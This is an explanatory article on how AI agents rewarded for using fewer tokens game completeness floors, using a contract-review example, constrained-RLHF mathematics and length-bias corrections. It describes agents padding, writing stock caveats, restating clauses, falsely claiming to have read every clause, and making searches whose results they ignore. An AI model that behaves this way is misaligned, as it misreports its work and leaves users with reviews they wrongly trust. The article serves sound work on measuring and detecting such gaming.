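# How AI agents game completeness and effort requirements, and how to measure and detect it

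## What a quality floor is and what it means to game one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls software tools to open files, run searches or execute code, reads the results, and continues until it produces an answer. Each step takes time and money, so developers often train agents to finish with fewer words or tool calls. This can lead an agent to skip work that the user needed. To prevent this, developers add a quality floor, a minimum level of measured quality that the agent must reach while it is trained to use less of both. If the measurement is poor, the agent can reach the minimum without doing the work that the measurement is meant to reflect, which is called superficial compliance.

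Suppose a small firm gives an agent a supply contract with ten clauses and asks what to worry about before signing. Each clause is in a separate file, which the agent has to call a tool to open. Clause 7 renews the contract for two years at a time unless the firm gives ninety days' notice. Clause 9 makes the firm liable for the supplier's losses without limit. The other eight are routine. Training rewards the agent for using few tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the developer has attached the condition that the review must "cover all ten" clauses.

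Real contract review works in much the same way. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on commercial contracts, describes junior legal assistants searching a company's contracts for particular risks before a buyer takes it over. The work can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes only to confirm that no major problem prevents the purchase. Much of what the client pays for is therefore assurance that a clause is harmless, which is worth something only if somebody has read the clause.

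### How a score shapes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way of adapting a language model to what people want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which answers are better and train a separate reward model to predict those judgements as a number. Third, the language model answers a large set of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule that turns a request into a response or, for an agent, into a series of actions. The score is the only information the algorithm receives about the quality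 of an answer. For example, if the people who compared contract reviews tended to prefer those with a neat heading for every clause, the reward model may score headings highly regardless of the text beneath them.

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human judgement costs around a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a language model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore often score responses with a judge, which is a language model given grading instructions. Some papers call it a verifier.

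For tasks without a single right answer, the judge often works from a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one task. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item requires the response to include exactly five distinct artefacts. This is a presence criterion, which a response satisfies by containing something. Another item requires the response to avoid unnecessary detail, which is an absence criterion. A rubric for reviewing the supply contract might have ten presence criteria of the form "the review addresses clause 1" and one absence criterion, "the review makes no statement that the contract contradicts".

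*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a checklist becomes a reward. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion. The reward is the combined weight of the good properties it found and the bad properties it did not find, divided by the total weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. Any of these answers can be wrong, and a response earns false credit when the judge marks a criterion as met that the response does not meet. To see how often this happens, Mahmoud and colleagues regrade the same responses with a panel of three stronger models that never contribute to the training reward. A judge or panel used this way is called a reference judge.

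### Why an agent rewarded for economy leaves work out

Tool calls use more compute than they appear to. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text a tool returns stays in the agent's context, the running record that the model processes again at every later step. An agent that opens clause 1 first will process it again each time it opens one of the other nine clauses, and once more when it writes the review.

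The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for every token or call. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that the best-scoring policy then stops before accuracy has peaked, once another token would add less to the score than the penalty subtracts. In the contract example, most clauses in most contracts are routine, so opening clauses 8, 9 and 10 gains little on average. A policy that stops at seven does well on average, but the firm that signs clause 9 bears the loss. The incentive to stop early can be strong. In the test data that Liu and colleagues use, the correct answer to about 70% of the questions is that the contract has no relevant clause, so a policy that always gave this answer without reading anything would be right on most questions.

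*HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening models' reasoning, addresses the same problem, that a simple length penalty can encourage very short, wrong answers. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that a uniform penalty on tool calls does not distinguish requests the model could answer unaided from those that require a lookup, so a harsh penalty can suppress tool use where the task needs it. At the extreme, an agent stops looking anything up. In one training run that Ye and colleagues report, an agent trained with a conventional efficiency reward ended up making 0.01 tool calls per attempt.

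### The need, the measure and the threshold

A quality floor tells a model to use as few resources as possible while keeping quality above a set level. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model to make its responses as short as possible while its success rate stays at or above a threshold, set at 0.8 for training on mathematics problems. Other papers use different names for the floor. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) minimises cost at a "reliability level" that the user chooses, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the term "minimum performance requirements". Constrained training commonly enforces the floor through a multiplier, a weight that rises automatically while the policy misses the floor and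 falls once the policy meets it.

Mathematics is an easier case because a program can check the final answer against a known solution. The supply contract has no answer key, and "cover all ten" conflates three different things.

- The help the user needs: the firm wants to know which clauses could hurt it, how, and that the remaining clauses are safe to sign.
- The proxy measure, meaning the quantity that somebody actually computes: this could be the review's word count, the number of clauses it mentions by number, or the number for which a judge answers yes to "does the review address this clause?"
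- The threshold: the level that the measure has to reach, here ten out of ten.

A floor can fail because of its threshold or its measure, and the two need different repairs. If the threshold is eight clauses out of ten, the agent can skip clauses 7 and 9 and still pass, however good the measure is. Raising the threshold to ten fixes that. But if the measure only counts clause numbers, the agent can meet the higher threshold by adding two more numbers.

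This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of clauses mentioned in a review is a fair guide to the number analysed when careful lawyers write it, but not when an AI agent has been trained with rewards for mentioning clauses.

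*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses the term reward hacking for training that shifts a policy towards outputs that score well on the proxy and do worse on the true objective. Superficial compliance is reward hacking applied to a quality floor. A policy usually gains nothing by going above the floor, so a gamed review tends to get an ordinary pass mark, with no suspiciously high score to reveal the gaming. Superficial compliance doesn't require any intention to cheat. If reviews with a stock sentence under each heading pass and take less effort to produce, the optimisation algorithm makes stock sentences more likely.

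### Five ways to cover ten clauses without reviewing them

Padding is text that adds length but no information. If the developer measures coverage by requiring a thousand words, the agent can open with three paragraphs on the importance of careful contract review and then summarise clause 2 twice in different words. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries, rejects target lengths because a model rewarded for approaching a set number of tokens can fill the space with repetition.

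Boilerplate caveats work better against a judge that checks for a comment on each clause. "This clause may carry legal risk and the parties should seek professional advice" is true of nearly any contract clause, so an agent can repeat it under ten headings and the judge will find an on-topic comment under each. One way to recognise this is to swap the comments on two clauses and see whether anything in the review becomes wrong.

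Restatement is harder to dismiss. The review reads: "Clause 7 provides that the agreement renews for successive two-year periods unless the customer gives ninety days' notice." The sentence is accurate and specific, and a judge with the criterion "discusses the renewal term" could reasonably mark it as met. The agent did open the file, but it skipped the analysis the firm asked for. It should have told the firm that missing one date commits it to two more years, and that it should negotiate the clause or put the deadline in a calendar.

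An agent can also claim to have read clauses that it never opened. The review begins "Having examined all ten clauses", but the log, which records the agent's tool calls and what they returned, shows that it opened only six files. The agent can write something plausible about the other four from the table of contents. Clause 9 is headed "Indemnity", and many contracts contain a mild, mutual indemnity, so the review describes clause 9 as standard. The firm gets a poor review and has no reason to check it, because the review falsely says that every clause was examined.

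An agent can get around a floor on effort by running searches and ignoring the results. Suppose the developer requires three legal searches per review. The agent runs three, and one returns a page on legal limits to automatic renewal, but the agent reviews clause 7 just as it would have without the page. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies one incentive for surplus calls: a reward for completing the required steps, with no penalty for extra calls, favours making more calls, because each one raises the chance of hitting a required step. *ATLAS* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that reasons about images. When the penalty for overuse was removed, the model produced up to 18.7 special "functional" tokens per response, merely to accumulate the reward attached to them.

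An honest search can come up empty, so a search that changes nothing isn't always fake. The sign to look for is a relevant result that has no effect on the conclusion. Ye and colleagues find that this pattern, where a useful cue appears but goes unused, is among those most associated with wrong answers. A dependence test checks for it directly by changing what the search returns and seeing whether the conclusion changes too.

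A reader can spot padding, boilerplate and restatement from the review alone, but usually has to compare the review with the log to find false claims of reading and ignored searches.

### Honest error, justified brevity and open refusal

An agent that works through clause 7 but reports thirty days' notice where the contract requires ninety has made an honest error. The error can hurt the firm as badly as boilerplate would, and possibly worse, because the review looks specific. But the agent did the work, so the developer needs a more accurate model or a second check, and redesigning the floor would not help much. It is often impossible to tell from the output alone whether an agent made an honest error or skipped the work. Liu and colleagues measure what they call laziness by counting how often a model answers "no related clause" when the contract contains one, and they acknowledge that low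 confidence could produce the same answer. A model that never gives this false answer may still do poor work. One small model in their comparison never gave it, yet scored only 0.188 on F1, a measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1, while GPT 4.1 scored 0.641.

A short review can also be complete. Clause 1 only names the parties, so "Clause 1: names and addresses, no issue" is enough. Agents also do a lot of unnecessary work. In 221 runs that Ye and colleagues examined, 68% of tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. A fall in calls or words is therefore weak evidence of skimping. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* makes the same point about reasoning, which may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed a popular answer without using the input. Similarly, an agent could write the same line about clause 1 whether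 it read the clause or guessed, and only the log shows whether it opened the file. A floor of fifty words per clause would penalise an agent that read the clause and reported it briefly, while an agent that guessed could meet the floor by padding.

In an open refusal, the agent falls short of the floor and says so. The review ends: "I reviewed clauses 1 to 6. I did not review clauses 7 to 10." The firm has less than it asked for, but it knows which clauses to send to a lawyer. Anthropic asks for this kind of candour in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it falls short, and describes the stance as that of a "transparent conscientious objector".

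A floor that counts clauses can undercut that aim. If it requires ten analysed clauses and gives no credit for disclosure, the candid review of six clauses fails and a review with ten stock caveats passes, even though the candid review is safer for the firm. Whoever sets the floor has to decide how to score an admitted gap. If an admitted gap scores the same as an empty review, and a concealed gap gets full marks, training will favour concealment.

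## Why a constraint tends to be met in the cheapest way

A developer who combines an efficiency reward with a quality floor sets the training algorithm a constrained optimisation problem. For the contract-reviewing agent, it reads:

*maximise expected efficiency, subject to expected measured completeness ≥ b*

Efficiency means using few tokens. Measured completeness is the share of the ten clauses that the judge credits as reviewed, and b is the threshold. "Expected" means averaged over the requests the agent receives and its possible responses to them. The problem doesn't include the firm's actual need, which is to know which clauses could hurt it. Two policies that use the same number of tokens and earn the same credit therefore count as equally good, even if only one involves reading the contract.

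### How the multiplier moves

Reinforcement learning maximises a single reward, so developers usually turn the condition into part of that reward. The standard tool is the Lagrangian, a formula that combines an objective and a constraint in one quantity:

*−(tokens used) + λ × (measured completeness − b)*

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how many extra tokens are worth using for a given gain in completeness. Training alternates between updating the policy to increase the combined quantity at the current λ and updating λ in proportion to the shortfall, which is b minus measured completeness. λ rises when completeness is below b and falls when it is above b, but never goes below zero.

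Gao and colleagues, who shortened mathematical reasoning while requiring a success rate of at least 0.8, found this gradual adjustment impractical for large models because it needs carefully tuned step sizes and a long run. Instead, they cut the token budget for a question if the model's recent success rate on it was at least 0.8, and otherwise reset the budget to the maximum. Average response length across five benchmarks fell from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens, while accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. So requiring a minimum success rate can work very well when a program can check the answers.

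### A worked example

In an illustrative case, the judge checking the work makes mistakes. Reviewing a clause properly takes 200 tokens, and the judge credits 95% of proper reviews. Naming a clause and adding a stock sentence takes only 15 tokens, and the judge credits 80% of these responses. That 80% is the false-credit rate.

If b is 0.75, an agent that properly reviews eight clauses and ignores the other two passes with an expected completeness of 8 × 0.95 ÷ 10, or 0.76, and uses 1,600 tokens. An agent that names all ten clauses but reviews none scores 0.80, so it passes by a wider margin and uses only 150 tokens.

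If an agent names every item and does nothing else, its expected completeness equals the false-credit rate, however many items there are. **Naming alone is therefore enough whenever the false-credit rate is at least b.** This is true however much effort honest work takes, and even if the judge credits every good review.

When b is above the false-credit rate, some real work becomes necessary. If the agent reviews a share r of the clauses and names the rest, its expected completeness is 0.95r + f(1 − r), where f is the false-credit rate. Setting this equal to b gives the smallest share that passes:

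*r = (b − f) ÷ (0.95 − f)*

With b at 0.9 and f still at 0.8, r is two thirds, so the agent has to review seven of the ten clauses, rounding up, and can still only name the other three. It will tend to skip reviewing the clauses that take longest to analyse, since that saves the most work. In the supply contract, it is more likely to skip the unlimited liability in clause 9 than the names and addresses in clause 1.

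If false credit is cut to 20% instead, then at b = 0.75 the passing review that takes the least effort contains eight properly reviewed clauses. Those eight are enough to pass, so the agent doesn't have to mention the other two. Getting all ten reviewed requires both changes.

| Threshold b | False-credit rate | Cheapest passing review | Expected completeness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80% | 0 reviewed, 10 named | 0.80 | 150 |
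| 0.90 | 80% | 7 reviewed, 3 named | 0.905 | 1,445 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 8 reviewed, 2 omitted | 0.76 | 1,600 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 10 reviewed | 0.95 | 2,000 |

The threshold b also has an upper limit. The judge credits only 95% of proper reviews, so no policy can reach an expected completeness of 1.0, which "cover all ten" literally requires. If b were set to 1.0, λ would keep rising until token use hardly mattered, and training would end up simply maximising the judge's score.

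Training is unlikely to produce honest reviewing before the agent learns to just name clauses, because naming becomes worthwhile at a much lower value of the multiplier λ. Each clause is a tenth of the total, and naming one adds 0.08 to expected completeness for 15 tokens, which is worthwhile once λ exceeds 187.5. Replacing a named clause with a proper review adds only another 0.015 and takes 185 more tokens, which is worthwhile once λ exceeds about 12,300. If λ starts at zero, it rises past 187.5, the agent begins naming every clause, completeness reaches 0.80, and λ falls again without getting close to 12,300. With false credit at 20%, the threshold for proper review is about 2,470, and λ reaches it because naming every clause leaves completeness far below the floor.

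Near the tipping point, the agent could also swing between naming everything and naming nothing. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes this as a general weakness of the standard updates, which can oscillate around the solution. The average of the policies produced during training is guaranteed to approach the solution, but the final policy, which is the one developers release, is not. The paper reduces the oscillation by basing each update on a prediction of the next one. A developer using the standard updates should at least measure completeness on the released version, rather than rely on the average over the run.

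An 80% false-credit rate is plausible even for a competent judge, because wording alone can produce pass rates that high. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

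### The case for a floor

The main argument for a floor is that once the policy meets it, raising measured completeness further earns no more reward. An agent that only has to reach 0.75 can therefore leave most of the judge's flaws unexploited, while one rewarded for ever higher scores has a reason to find them all.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues built on this idea by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As an independent check, they averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety. As training raised either reward, the independent score rose and then fell. The researchers called the turning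 point the proxy point.

They then used the proxy points as thresholds. The model had to reach them while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour, rather than maximise the two rewards. This beat ordinary training with fixed weights on the rewards, and it held up better when they tripled the training time. But the thresholds had to be about right. Setting them 10% lower made performance level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher let training go past the point where the rewards were useful. Finding the proxy points also required some access to the independent score, which stood in for human judgement, and a developer who could measure true completeness that readily would have less need of a proxy.

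The result supports floors in general, but only weakly supports combining a floor with an efficiency reward. Once Moskovitz's model had reached its thresholds, the remaining pressure pushed it back towards its original way of writing, which was a reasonable outcome. For the contract agent, the remaining pressure is towards whichever passing review uses the fewest tokens, which may be ten stock sentences.

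Stopping early also helps only if the measure is sound at low scores and goes wrong at high ones. In the worked example, false credit is the easiest credit to get from the first clause onwards. Wahi makes a similar point with a calculation over five possible outputs, in which a model produces the most common output half the time. A tightly limited optimiser raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.60 when the scorer overrated rare outputs. When the scorer instead overrated the most common output, the same optimiser cut true quality to 0.04 while the score reached 0.87. Limiting the optimisation did not protect against an error close to ordinary behaviour, and adding a stock caveat about legal risk is very ordinary behaviour for a language model.

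### Choosing the best of the outputs that pass

Safety research offers some evidence on what happens when a system optimises one thing subject to an imperfect check on another. In constrained best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses to a request, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward score, all without changing the language model's weights. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied cases where the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe.

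When a system filters responses with a safety model and then chooses among them by reward, the risk of returning an unsafe one depends on contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses among those the safety model lets through. Amplification is how much choosing by reward then favours them. In a simulated example, 1% of all responses were unsafe but passed the check, and their reward scores were much noisier than those of safe responses, so a few scored extremely high. With one response to choose from, the system returned an unsafe one 2.3% of the time. With 8,192, it did so 99.96% of the time. Picking at random among the passing responses did not cause this increase.

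The increase was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts and used a separate classifier to decide which were truly unsafe. As N went from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model and everything else unchanged, the share fell to 6.8%. The safety check had let through the same responses in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked them.

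Amplification therefore depends on whether the reward favours responses that pass without doing the work. An efficiency reward usually does, because skipping the work tends to make a review shorter. Suppose one review in a hundred merely names the clauses and still passes, and all such reviews are shorter than any review that does the work. A system that returns the shortest passing review will return a gamed one 63% of the time when it chooses from 100 reviews, and 99% of the time when it chooses from 500.

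That extends the safety result to completeness, which Wachi and colleagues did not test. Their theory covers a fixed check applied once to independently generated responses, but in training each round of scores changes what the policy produces next. They suggest that this kind of feedback may amplify errors more strongly, but they do not establish it. Their system also checked every response separately, whereas the floor in the formula above applies to an average. The conclusion that carries over most safely is that you cannot tell from a check's average accuracy how it will perform once something else selects among the outputs that pass.

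In some cases, no minimum score can rule out gaming. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a robot that can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, with a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. A hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and one that delivered it to the bin scored 23.9, so the hiding policy would meet any minimum that the delivering policy could meet. An agent trained with only the sensor score as its reward scored 23 and delivered no dirt.

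Osei then penalised the cheating itself, with penalties for each use of the rug and for any dirt the robot still had at the end. The new agent also scored 23, but it delivered two of the four pieces of dirt and never used the rug. Osei had to know both tricks in advance and give the agent demonstrations of honest cleaning, and trained it on only one layout. Still, a developer who knows that agents repeat stock sentences could penalise the repetition directly, as well as raising b.

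### Averages let easy requests pay for hard ones

A floor on expected completeness applies only to the average, so an agent can meet it by being thorough where that takes fewer tokens. Suppose half of the firm's contracts are standard, at 50 tokens per clause to review, half are bespoke, at 400, and the judge never makes a mistake. With b at 0.75, the policy that uses the fewest tokens reviews all ten clauses of every standard contract and five clauses of every bespoke one, which averages exactly 0.75. The clients with bespoke contracts, who probably need the review most, have only half their clauses reviewed.

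Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the equivalent problem in safety training "safety compensation". They give each response a harm score and count it as safe if the score is zero or less. A model that gets −10 on one prompt and +5 on another averages −2.5 and passes, though the second response is unsafe. They also found a model whose average score was acceptable while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training against the average did not make it safer, because the constraint had already been met. Their alternative counts only the violations, so a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. Training on that measure reduced the number of unsafe responses.

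An average can be the right choice for a budget. *LACONIC* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of maximising task reward under a limit on average length. It deliberately sets the limit across all prompts, so that an olympiad problem can use tokens left over from simple arithmetic. Moving tokens to harder requests is helpful, but a completeness floor should prevent an agent from offsetting incomplete answers to hard requests with more complete answers to easy ones.

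A floor for each request, like the one Gao and colleagues set for each mathematics question, stops easy requests from compensating for hard ones, but it doesn't remove false credit. If the judge credits 80% of the named clauses in one contract, an agent that only names the clauses still meets a floor of 0.75 for that contract. Applying the floor to every response also introduces luck. Suppose each review must earn credit for at least eight of its ten clauses, and the judge's errors are independent of one another. A complete, honest review passes 99% of the time. A review that only names the clauses passes 68% of the time, while one that properly reviews eight clauses and omits two passes 66% of the time. In practice, a judge that accepts a stock sentence once may well accept it ten times, so the agent that only names clauses could pass more often than this.

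Strict floors also face technical objections. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise Lagrangian training because its guarantees hold only on average over the training run. They use a fixed penalty that applies whenever the expected cost is over the limit. But they too avoid constraining each response, arguing that this would mean optimising against the worst possible response, which makes training brittle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF, an influential constrained method, offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even its average limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. Any such guarantee covers only the measured quantity, so an agent could satisfy it with high confidence just by naming clauses.

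### Where thresholds come from

The choice of the threshold b is often less principled than the mathematics around it. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) used about 74,000 existing comparisons between pairs of responses to train a policy to be as safe as possible while keeping helpfulness above a floor. To set the floor, they took the average helpfulness score of a reference policy and the average from always choosing the response with the higher helpfulness score, and required the new policy to close 70% of the gap between them. This gave a threshold of −0.6473, and the policy met it on test data with a score of −0.6287.

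The paper says this threshold is "not an externally calibrated welfare floor". It represents a fraction of the improvement available from the responses in the dataset, as estimated by the paper's own reward model. If both responses to a request are poor, closing 70% of the gap between them still leaves the user with a poor response. The value −0.6473 also has no meaning by itself because, as the paper points out, people's comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged but moves the average relative to a fixed threshold. An absolute floor therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't supply.

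*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, bases its threshold on physicians' judgement. A response scores zero until it meets a minimum number of rubric criteria, then earns more credit for each further one. For example, with 30 criteria and a minimum of 10, a response that meets 9 scores zero, one that meets 10 scores 1/21, and one that meets all 30 gets full marks. Unlike a simple pass mark, this rewards improvement after a response passes. The minimum is also easier to interpret than a reward score, because a doctor can judge whether ten criteria are enough. But a response can still get credit for criteria it only appears to meet, so the scoring needs a judge that is hard to fool.

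Wherever b comes from, the worked example shows that it must be higher than the false-credit rate. Otherwise the floor requires no real work. A developer who chooses 0.75 because it sounds demanding, without knowing the false-credit rate, can't tell which row of the table applies.

### Most experiments maximise the measure

Most experiments on gaming completeness train a policy to score as high as possible on a completeness measure, rather than to meet a minimum, and then check whether quality has kept up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained medical models on detailed rubrics and held out a set of physician-written criteria on whether a response makes the right decision for the user. When rubric items were combined in the usual way, the rubric score rose while the score on the physicians' criteria fell below the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained on rubric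 scores. In 33% of 718 comparisons on medical questions, rubric grading favoured the trained model while judges without the rubric preferred the original.

These experiments show that policies can find the weaknesses in a completeness measure. They are much weaker evidence of how often a policy would use those weaknesses to meet a floor, and could overestimate or underestimate it. Maximisation keeps rewarding higher scores long after a floor would have been met, so some of the gaming may appear only at scores that no floor would demand. That would make floors look more prone to gaming than they are.

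The worked example shows how the opposite could happen. An agent that maximises measured completeness, with no penalty for tokens, properly reviews all ten clauses, because the judge credits 95% of proper reviews but only 80% of clauses that are merely named. With the efficiency reward and a floor of 0.75 added, the agent reviews none of them, even though the judge is the same. A measure that holds up when an agent maximises it can therefore still fail when used as a floor. The gaming may also take a different form, since a maximiser can add material to try to gain more credit, while an agent penalised for every token has reason to write as little as will pass.

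None of the experiments that use constraints tests this directly. Gao and colleagues combined a minimum requirement with pressure to be brief, but could check the answers. Moskovitz and colleagues used imperfect measures, but rewarded closeness to the original model. Latham and Moharrami reported only their own estimated scores, and Wachi and colleagues selected among finished responses without training on them. A direct test would train an agent to use few tokens subject to a constraint on a judge's completeness score, at several values of b, and have someone other than that judge read the reviews.

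## Measuring the amount written: length and number of claims

The simplest quality floors are minimum counts. A contract review might need at least a thousand words, ten headed sections or twenty stated facts. A program can easily count words and headings, but an agent can also produce them without opening the contract. A word minimum can even encourage skimping, because an agent that has to write a thousand words can't save much effort on the writing, so the way left to save effort is to open fewer files and think less about them.

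Developers who never set a word minimum may still have one in effect, because many judges and reward models give longer answers higher scores.

### How length enters a helpfulness score

Grading instructions are one source of the problem. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models that answer questions about images to be both helpful and safe. Their instructions for rating helpfulness from 0 to 3 tell the judge to ignore length, but also say that "a brief or insufficiently detailed response should not receive a high helpfulness score". A judge can't follow both rules when a brief answer is complete. Under the second rule, "Clause 1: names and addresses, no issue" would lose marks, while three sentences restating clause 1 might not.

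One of their published comparisons shows the effect. A user asks how to get around the security measures in a picture. One response lists general tips on passwords and software updates, and the other briefly names some attack methods. According to the written verdict, the list doesn't directly address the question but is still more helpful, because the other response is "very brief and lacks detail". The list is the safer answer, but the instructions exclude safety from the helpfulness score.

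Training on human preferences can also make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: answers to web questions, technical answers and assistant conversations. On web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers then sorted answers into 20-token bands by length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2% of the reward gain remained for web questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical answers.

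They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On web questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On conversations, the rates were 64% for the length formula and 63% for ordinary RLHF.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favoured longer answers, but that would not fully explain the results. On web questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suspect that a penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, which led the length-trained model to write more descriptive text. Pressure to write more can therefore add some real content, depending on what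 else training discourages.

More recent judges no longer share the same length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found that three preferred longer answers, one preferred concise answers and one was close to neutral. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated one in at least 88% of test pairs, so they weren't judging by length alone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested, but the direction and size varied. Each judge therefore needs its own test, such as scoring the same reviews with and without added filler.

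### Correcting for length

Early corrections for length bias often removed useful information too. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their web-question data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Subtracting a length penalty during training stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

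*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected the AlpacaEval evaluation for answer length. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's answers to 805 requests. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. This rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

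The correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

*probability of preferring the model = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)*

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term reflects the general quality of the two models, and the instruction term reflects how hard each request is. The length term depends on how much longer one answer is than the other, and it levels off for large differences. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long. The baseline model's range of win rates narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

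This correction doesn't address filler that replaces analysis. If a review full of stock caveats is as long as the baseline's review, the length term is zero. The regression also can't fully separate a judge's preference for length from the value of the extra content. If a model wins on complicated contracts because it writes more about them, the regression can attribute some of that deserved credit to length, and the correction then removes it.

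Dubois and colleagues identified another weakness, which matters more for agents that skimp. A developer could deliberately shorten answers wherever the model performs poorly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length, and the correction would restore the lost credit. To limit this, they kept the length term small so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. An agent that skips difficult work produces the same pattern without anyone planning it, because its bad answers are also short.

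Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, corrected the reward model itself, in three stages:

1. They trained an ordinary reward model and let it pick up its usual length bias.
2. They trained a small second model to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped.
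3. They trained the reward model further, with two aims: to keep predicting human preferences, and to make its scores as unrelated as possible to the length-only prediction. The two models took turns training, so that the curve kept up with the changing bias.

In one of two tests, the uncorrected reward model picked the answer people preferred 80.7% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 56.9% when it was the shorter one. After correction, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%. A language model trained on the corrected reward model's choices wrote 757 characters on average instead of 1,089, and won more comparisons.

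Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop from 80.7% to 73.6% is harmless, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those cases without understanding anything. Better results in later tests support their argument. But some of those longer answers were presumably better because they were more complete, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many of them the corrected model now undervalues. The length-only curve also ignores the request, so it predicts the same reward for 300 tokens defining a word as for 300 tokens reviewing a contract. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

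OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a simpler adjustment for HealthBench, a family of health benchmarks. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the positive criteria in a rubric, so OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings and estimated how quickly scores rose with length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its original score. On the main benchmark, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

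| Model | Mean length (characters) | Original HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

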